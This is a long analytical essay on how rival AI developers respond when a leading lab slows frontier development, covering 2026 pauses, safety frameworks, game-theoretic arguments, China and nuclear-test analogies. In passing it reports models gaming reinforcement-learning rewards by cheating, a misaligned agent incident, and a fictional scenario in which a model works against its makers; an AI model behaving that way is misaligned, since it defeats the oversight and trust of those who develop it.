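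Information about a failure prompted this reaction, the best-documented by one developer to another in these cases. OpenAI could have had the same effect by publishing the details without slowing down.

Each company could also see little of what the other was doing. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, though a partial pause was probably in force at the time. The statement was consistent with the pause because Anthropic had stopped only some kinds of training, but a rival reading it would have concluded that Anthropic was working at full speed. Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

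### Responses in September and November

When OpenAI paused again in September, Anthropic seems to have carried on. In a study of Anthropic between August and October, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index in November. This doesn't show that OpenAI's pause caused Anthropic to speed up. The pause was short, METR's estimate had a wide range, and a model released in November had probably been in development well before 20 September.

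Rivals were under little government pressure to match either slowdown. The day after OpenAI's pause became public, American developers still had no common limit on the speed of development, and President Trump had just told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI used the interval to propose its own standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

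On 30 November, hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI had probably planned the essay beforehand, since it appeared so quickly. By 5 December, rivals had had only five days to respond, which is too short for a change in anyone's training plans to become visible.

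Less is known about the other developers. Anthropic was only the second leading lab to reveal a pause, so Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies had evidently not revealed one by 2 September. Google DeepMind and Meta employees had signed the July letter, and Axios reported that every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents, so some of these companies had similar reasons to slow. One of them may have slowed work privately, as Anthropic did in April.

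Rival labs' product releases wouldn't settle how they responded to a slowdown. A model that comes out a few weeks after a competitor slows had almost certainly finished most of its training before the slowdown. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before OpenAI had publicly mentioned slowing down, so that release can't have been an attempt to take advantage. A release brought forward by a week or two might be a reaction, but outsiders would need to know the original date. Changes in training schedules, chip orders or hiring plans would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

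One safety practice, embedding evaluators in AI developers, may have begun to spread in the autumn. Anthropic committed on its own to giving embedded evaluators roughly the access employees have, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. This fits his view that good practice spreads through recruits. But a practice that attracts recruits is easier to copy than a delay, and embedding evaluators doesn't by itself slow a developer.

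### Shared causes and a small number of cases

OpenAI and Anthropic might have slowed in the same summer even if each had ignored the other. They had similar incidents within weeks of each other, and both were preparing to go public and facing a new federal review of their models. Employees of both had signed the same letter. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning that rewarded models for cheating.

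Each company had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its rival's speed. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right, a company that pauses recovers some of the lost time by keeping people who might otherwise have gone to a competitor.

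A handful of slowdowns by two companies within eight months is too small a sample to reliably estimate how often rivals match a slowdown. A competitor may also have quietly sped up. Still, the slowdowns are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that commercial pressure makes any slowdown impossible without a rule that binds everyone. Two close competitors accepted delays while both were courting investors. But the delays were short or partial, and a company that accepts a two-week delay may refuse one of six months.

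The cases also differ in how clearly they involve a leader slowing down. In November, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on Epoch AI's index, so its delay is a reasonably clear example. It's less certain that OpenAI was ahead in August or September. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and had a stronger model in internal use, and outsiders couldn't compare either with Astra. If OpenAI was behind, Anthropic's decision to carry on in September is an example of how a leader responds when a follower slows down, which is a different problem.

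### How much time the steps cost

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, and the pretraining run can use what the company learns. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay's effect.

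The group expects the 14-day wait to matter more, provided it lasts throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It gives estimates for two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
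| 60–90-day wait throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The wait applies to every new model, so the AI doing the research is always somewhat older than the best AI the company has built. Each model therefore takes longer to produce its successor, and the delays add up. This is probably why a 14-day wait can delay the second milestone by more than 14 days.

These figures are all medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland himself describes as generous. Anthropic's 14-day commitment is an experiment and covers only models that advance the frontier. If the company ended it early, or if many improvements fell outside it, the delay would be shorter.

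There is less evidence about OpenAI's pauses. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The September pause lasted at most 11 days. Work that had to move to new systems could have lost more time than that, but researchers could have used some of the pause for planning and analysis.

Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial", which can be true even if the date at which AI can automate research moves by only two or three days. Customers may have to wait several extra weeks for Anthropic's next large model, and a competitor could win business in that time. A rival that cares mostly about sales therefore gains more from the delay than one that cares mostly about automating research first.

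Late in 2025, the gap between the best models from the leading American developers was about three and a half months. Two or three days would be 2–3% of a lead that size, and four weeks would be about a quarter. A rival that carried on while Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait would therefore eventually make a noticeable gain. If only one company adopted the longer wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, it could lose its whole lead before the second milestone.

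## What developers have said they would do if a rival slowed or did not

Rivals have had only days to react to Anthropic's November delay, so their written policies and public promises are the best guide to what they intend. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they require when a model has them. Several of these frameworks cover how the developer would respond to a careless competitor, but hardly any cover how it would respond to one that slows down.

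### What safety frameworks allow

OpenAI added the best-known clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

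Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. One fear is that developers with clauses like this would relax their safeguards in turn until none had any left. The last condition should prevent this between two developers that both keep to it, because the first to relax would still be the more protective of the two and so would give the other no excuse to go lower. But a single reckless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

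A leader that slows down doesn't trigger the clause, because it hasn't released anything dangerous. The clause therefore gives OpenAI no grounds to relax its safeguards when a rival slows. It also gives OpenAI no reason to slow down itself, since it covers safeguards and not speed. The clause may change, however. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

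Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, it replaced the pause commitment with a narrower one, to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

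This commitment depends on whether Anthropic is ahead. A rival's slowdown could bring it into force by creating or lengthening Anthropic's lead, while a rival that caught up would release Anthropic from it. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile plays a similar part, but both firms in that profile hold back once they are level, whereas Anthropic's commitment seems to lapse at that point. Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead, and rivals can't easily check.

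Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of its own measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This rewards other developers for protecting their models well, but not for building them slowly.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. A model may no longer count as "uniquely" enabling an attack once a competitor has released a similar one, so the rule may restrict Meta less if a leader releases a dangerous model than if the leader withholds it.

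### Promises from June to September

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should decide on a slowdown. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. They wanted developers to be able to verify that rivals worldwide had slowed, so that nobody could use an agreement to get ahead in secret. They argued that without a way to verify this, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic said it expected to slow if others near the frontier verifiably did so.

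OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules, and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". A rival's slowdown could therefore meet Anthropic's condition but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's statement is also more informative, because the company described what it would do if its rivals had slowed and it were free to race. If Anthropic means what it said, it is in an assurance game. OpenAI's position is consistent with either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

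In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted only the option of a pause later.

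The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

By September, some of the same people thought it was time to slow down. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that more capable agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident could have done catastrophic damage.

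Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Under his proposal, democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which does not slow any developer's work.

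*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although his company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed an hour and a half later. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed that evening and added that the details needed working through. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, none of the three commits his company to slowing down, alone or with others.

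Amodei limited his own proposal, warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. American companies acting together could gain a year at most, and only by giving up their whole lead. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that slowed it down.

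### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

A few days before the essay, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump said afterwards that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

The Chinese government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, which was unlikely to persuade China. Guo's remarks leave open whether China would slow down if the United States did. The two governments have some contact on the subject, and Amodei later praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

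David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown would look like an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture (rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain). But Sacks had also spent the day promoting the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, which implies that a company would be making a mistake if it took up his dare.

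Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slowdown. That is a fair reason for suspicion, since slowing every developer would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. But protecting a lead doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed with the call, because a general slowdown would tend to keep them behind.

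### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, and then an independent auditor, should check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should oversee both checks and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies had already put several of these practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher,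 2026).

None of these duties limits how fast a company may advance. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually include one on speed. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law.

The signatories also declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A signatory therefore can't use a rival's carelessness as an excuse, and it doesn't have to slow down when a rival does.

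Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility. The outside auditor is probably the most useful part for a future slowdown, because the auditor could also confirm that a company had stopped a training run.

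### Why promises to match can leave everyone racing

Suppose two developers each promise to slow down if the other does. They keep their promises whether both slow down or both race. If they are already racing, neither has to slow down until the other does.

Each developer could still slow if it believed the other was about to. With the assurance payoffs given earlier, a developer should slow if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. This condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If there are four developers, as in the September endorsements, and one that races spoils the result for the rest, each needs to see more than a one-in-three chance that all three others will slow. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to give each of them a chance of about 69%.

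A promise does little to raise that figure. In the same game, even a developer that intends to race benefits if its rival slows, so it would make the same promise as an honest developer.

Verification makes the promise more credible, because developers can prove they have kept it and are caught if they break it. It also removes an excuse, since a company that wants to carry on could otherwise always claim that its rivals haven't really slowed.

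Verification alone doesn't start a slowdown. If every developer is waiting for another to slow down first, evaluators can only confirm that none has. The developers also need to slow down together, for example by agreeing on a date when evaluators will check every company's training runs, with everyone free to resume if any company has cheated. Amodei's plan includes evaluators who could do these checks, but leaves the agreement to companies and governments.

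Alternatively, one developer could slow first. Its rivals would then only have to judge whether it has really slowed and for how long. The first developer bears the whole loss if nobody follows, so it would do well to start with a short slowdown that others can check, and to extend it only if they join. Anthropic's delay in November was short enough to be this kind of first step, but the company tied the delay's length to its own progress on safety and did not offer to extend it if rivals slowed too.

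### What the promises predict

Companies have been fairly reliable in keeping promises about specific steps within their own control. Anthropic promised in September to embed outside evaluators and had begun working with them by November. OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. This is the clearest case so far of a close rival following another developer's safety step, but OpenAI had also signed the accord in the meantime, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason.

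Written thresholds also have some influence. According to Nolan, OpenAI had pledged to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of risk until it had better controls. That is partly why it slowed work on Astra in August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level for cyber capability and required stronger safeguards, and it released Astra within days. Someone who knew of the pledge could have predicted a slowdown regardless of what rivals were doing, but perhaps not that it would be so short.

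A company can also rewrite a rule when the rule starts to restrict what it can do. OpenAI was revising its framework in the same weeks that Astra approached the threshold, and Anthropic had already narrowed its pause commitment in February.

General statements in favour of pacing are a much poorer guide to what developers will do. Seventeen days after Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent. It could have built them on models it already had, so the launch doesn't prove that Altman was insincere.

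Lobbying against a bill is better evidence of what a company would do than a post in favour of pacing, because the company is spending money to stop a particular rule. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI might reply that it wants national rules instead of state ones, which would fit what it said in June. But outside audits are also the most likely way for rivals to learn whether OpenAI had slowed.

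Staffing could also indicate what developers would do, but the best-known report on it is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Promises to match a rival are the hardest to test. Anthropic seems to have carried on during OpenAI's September pause, but that didn't break its June promise, because OpenAI was only one of several developers near the frontier and no outsider had verified the pause.

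## Strategic arguments about catching up, imitation and China

In the autumn of 2026, people who all thought AI might cause a catastrophe disagreed about whether a careful developer should stop alone, and much of the dispute was about how its rivals would respond. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued against a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters hold that a developer worried about AI should stop building it whether or not others do, and that its worried employees should resign.

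Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together until a company that doesn't is about to overtake them. They would work on alignment during the pause, then release their system.

### Handing the frontier to a less careful developer

People who oppose a leader stopping alone argue that a less careful follower would take its place. They also hold that the danger comes mainly from whoever is in front, so they conclude that stopping would make the world less safe.

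Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that precautions such as monitoring and delays are expensive, and that companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes an early pause look less useful. The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he writes that his views are independent of it.

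The first premise holds only if the pause lasts longer than the lead. A leader that is four months ahead and stops for one month is still about three months ahead when it starts again. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends a pause of this kind. A developer would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams without first negotiating a definition with competitors.

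Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if their rivals do. Such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. His own plan has a similar problem at the end of the pause, when the developer has to judge whether any rival has joined. While it is catching up, a rival that will later pause looks the same as one that never will. Fixing the pause's length in advance would at least let the developer put off that judgment until it decides whether to extend the pause.

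The second premise, that the leader is more careful than its replacement, may be true today but matter little. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that a company can't use a lead for safety until it has built one, so in practice Alexander's fallback requires careful companies to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that advancing capabilities shortens the time left to prepare. Alexander replies, as quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that a pause among careful companies is only his second choice after a mutual pause by everyone. He accepts that they might fail to arrange it.

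Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project are more pessimistic. In *AI 2040*, they expect the winner of the race to have little lead and not to slow down alone to reduce the risk. If they are right, there is little point in keeping a careful company in front. Alexander wants alignment researchers to work with AI on the brink of superintelligence, so his plan depends on the company giving up its lead when the lead is most valuable. Anthropic has given up some weeks. The argument depends on whether it would give up months at that point, which nobody can observe in advance.

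### More developers at the frontier

A leader that pauses for longer than its lead faces more competition when it resumes, because followers have caught up. Each developer then has less lead time to use for precautions. In most of the race models discussed earlier, a crowded frontier is more dangerous, although in Polborn's 2025 model it is safer.

The argument is strongest if leads normally grow. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that races without a finishing line tend to produce one entrenched leader, who then has less reason to trade safety for speed. A pause would interrupt that process, but there is little sign of such entrenchment in AI. The gap between American and Chinese models has widened and narrowed since 2023, and in July Euronews (2026) described Chinese models as almost on par with Western ones and available for anyone to download.

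Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that leads stay small because more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to reach it. If so, followers will reach the leader's current level a few months after the leader did, with or without a pause. A pause matters because it lets them catch up before the leader has moved on.

There is also a case for letting rivals catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, joint restraint begins only once the follower has caught up. Larsen and colleagues recommend deliberately letting dozens of companies catch up. They fear that if one developer won the race, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligent AI for some months. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until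 2040.

However, those companies catch up under a deal that already binds them, while followers that catch up during one company's pause have agreed to nothing. Theundecided question is whether developers hold back once their capabilities are level. OpenAI and Anthropic were close in capability when both slowed in the summer of 2026, which is mildly encouraging, but they slowed mostly because of their own security incidents.

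### Followers that depend on the leader

A leader that slows down may also slow its followers, if they get much of their progress from its work and can't easily replace it. One way to use that work is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer gains some of the stronger model's skill without having to discover how to produce it.

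In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The official's account supports the case for restrictions, and people close to the developers may prefer to credit their engineers.

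A simple calculation shows why the share matters and why it matters less than one might expect. Suppose a follower is eight months behind and keeps pace with the leader. The leader then stops completely, and the amount the follower learns from it shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from the leader | Months to catch up after the leader stops |
|---|---|
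| None | 8 |
| 25% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 11.1 |
| 75% | 14.8 |

If the leader stops for six weeks, a follower that owes half its progress to the leader still gains about five and three-quarter weeks, because it hasn't yet used up what the leader has already released. The follower's dependence therefore gives the leader almost no protection in a short pause, though it does help in a long one. Withholding a release while training continues would slow a dependent follower sooner, since it can't distil a model it can't use.

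Followers can also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states. A company that slows down to improve its security may therefore delay a foreign follower as well as itself.

None of this helps much against an American rival, which has plenty of chips and does its own research. Even Chinese developers may be held back less by their reliance on imitation than by a shortage of chips. In a policy paper about American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and attributes the democracies' lead in it partly to export controls. If the leader slowed, a follower short of chips would still lack them, but it would have more time to catch up.

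If American developers managed to block distillation for a year, the size of the gap afterwards would show how much Chinese developers had depended on it. If the gap had clearly widened, that would support the American official's view, provided that export controls hadn't changed at the same time.

### The Race to the Top

Rivals may also copy a leader's precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes how his "Race to the Top" works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

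For this to work, candidates or customers must care about a practice, be able to see who follows it, and matter enough to a rival to justify the expense of adopting it. Askell and colleagues see some grounds for optimism about employees, many of whom care about the social effects of their work. They are less hopeful about customers, who can't easily judge how safe an AI system is. Much of the harm from an unsafe system could also fall on people who never bought it.

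The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own testimony. He doesn't name the practices, count the cases or compare them with practices that failed to spread. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators fits his account, but the White House Accord could also explain it. Karpf trusts regulation more than leading by example, because he thinks commercial incentives shape any new technology. He notes that Anthropic was expected to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion.

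Slowing down is especially hard to spread through imitation, because a rival that copies a delay will be late too. Some startup customers were already uneasy about pacing, so customers may reward the company that doesn't slow down, though safety researchers might prefer the one that does.

Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, but that staying in front accelerates the field. A leader that slows may therefore lose some of its influence over the followers it hopes to persuade. Comparing records of why candidates rejected each company with the dates when the companies changed their practices could test his claim, but only the companies have those records.

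### Followers in the AI Futures Project's scenarios

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a story about a race between a fictional American leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese follower, DeepCent, which is two months behind. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down because of evidence that OpenBrain's best model is working against its makers. The company later shuts the model off and trains a weaker one that people can monitor. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old one.

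DeepCent rushes ahead while OpenBrain slows down, and catches up in about two months. It suspects that its own model has the same flaw, but it can't slow down without falling behind, so the Chinese government settles for a quick alignment method that doesn't work. The leaders of OpenBrain's American rivals agree to support a partial government takeover of their companies in return for a part in the project and other concessions. The US government then effectively shuts down their most advanced projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, and OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again.

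The leader can slow down in this story because its government removes some followers and gives it five times as much computing power as the remaining one. China wants a mutual slowdown only when it fears that the American advantage will become insurmountable. The first talks fail because neither side trusts the other to comply. The story reflects the forecasters' judgment about how such rivals would behave and isn't evidence that they would, and the forecasters don't recommend that ending.

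The group recommended something quite different by December 2026. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The United States would also try to slow China down.

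Amodei opposes a full pause, and writes in his September essay that failing to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian states. He and Lifland disagree partly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough.

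A pause lets China catch up, which could make an agreement easier for it to accept. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But he also thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle AI development, presumably China's, to get a mutual deal. An early pause might weaken that threat if it uses up the American lead, although export controls could continue throughout. It would be most useful to know how Beijing would respond to a specific, verifiable offer, and a short pause would be one way to find out.

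### Self-interest between states

Self-interest could be enough to make a state hold back if racing is bad for the state that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is, partly because the winner may not be able to dominate a rival close behind. Haste also raises several risks, such as loss of control, misuse and preventive war, and solving alignment would directly address only loss of control. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before the next replaces it.

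Roussel and colleagues' model gives an idea of how much a state has to fear a catastrophe before it will hold back. Take two equally capable states, and suppose for simplicity that one racing alone is sure to win, at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. Pausing together is worth 1 − *W*/2 to each state, while racing against a paused rival is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A state therefore prefers to match the pause when

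*C* > (*W*/2 − 0.15)/0.15.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the catastrophe has to be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning, the threshold falls to about 0.7. Under these assumptions, a state still does better by racing if its rival races, so even states that fear the catastrophe have to trust each other not to race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a catastrophe is growing. They cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it was demonstrably safe. These results are weak evidence about the values of *C* that matter in the model, those of the American and Chinese leaderships. The leaders' private estimates of the danger would be better evidence than their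 public reactions to September's calls for a slowdown.

### Sabotage as a brake on rivals

Followers could also attack a leader that was about to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that the threat of sabotage should deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training project to missile strikes on data centres.

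If the theory is right, rivals have less reason to attack a leading country that slows down, because it isn't close to dominance. The leader's government can also threaten any follower that uses the slowdown to seek dominance itself, so it can wait without trusting anyone. This weakens the argument that a pause would let an authoritarian state dominate the world.

But the protection depends on rivals being able to see that the leader has slowed. A foreign government that hears of a pause might suspect a secret project and attack anyway, and the staff cuts or release delays that companies announce would do little to reassure it. Larsen and colleagues' plan includes a similar threat, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction", but combines it with complete openness about AI research. Deterrence also doesn't help a company worried about a domestic competitor, because Anthropic, for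 example, can't threaten OpenAI's data centres.

The threats might fail and the attacks might happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states in a race would consider both sabotage and military strikes, and they warn that AI could already make nuclear deterrence less stable by helping states find each other's missiles and submarines. A follower might also strike too late, after the leader had copied its model to other sites, or too early, at a project that posed no threat. The theory therefore depends on each government being able to find the other's most advanced project and disable it in time, without starting a war.

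## When one side stopped first in weapons programmes

No AI developer has yet slowed down for long enough to show how its rivals would respond, but weapons programmes provide older cases, and historians can now read some of the records. The United States matched a Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 and refused to match another in 1985. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but secretly expanded its own programme.

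### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public alarm about fallout grew. At the end of March 1958, having just finished a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American records to show how much political pressure the announcement put on Washington. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

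American officials doubted the Soviet motive. State Department analysts thought Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Alexander Akalovsky, who interpreted at the negotiations, recalled in a collection of diplomats' oral histories (ADST, 2016) that the Soviets had pushed for a permanent ban in 1957 knowing the Americans would refuse it.

The United States joined anyway, partly because a halt would preserve its lead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told President Eisenhower that the country would probably be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958. Scientists meeting in Geneva that summer also concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for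 a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. He got Britain to join by agreeing to share weapons designs. All three countries carried out more tests that September and October, so the Soviet Union had abandoned its own halt before the joint one began.

The joint halt lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Eisenhower extended it in 1959 over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time magazine reported. But the negotiators never agreed on inspections. In January 1959, American scientists announced that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. They relied on an Air Force estimate that greatly exaggerated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and because the work was so secret, nobody found the mistake for several years. The Soviets had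 their own reason to resist inspectors. Khrushchev later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

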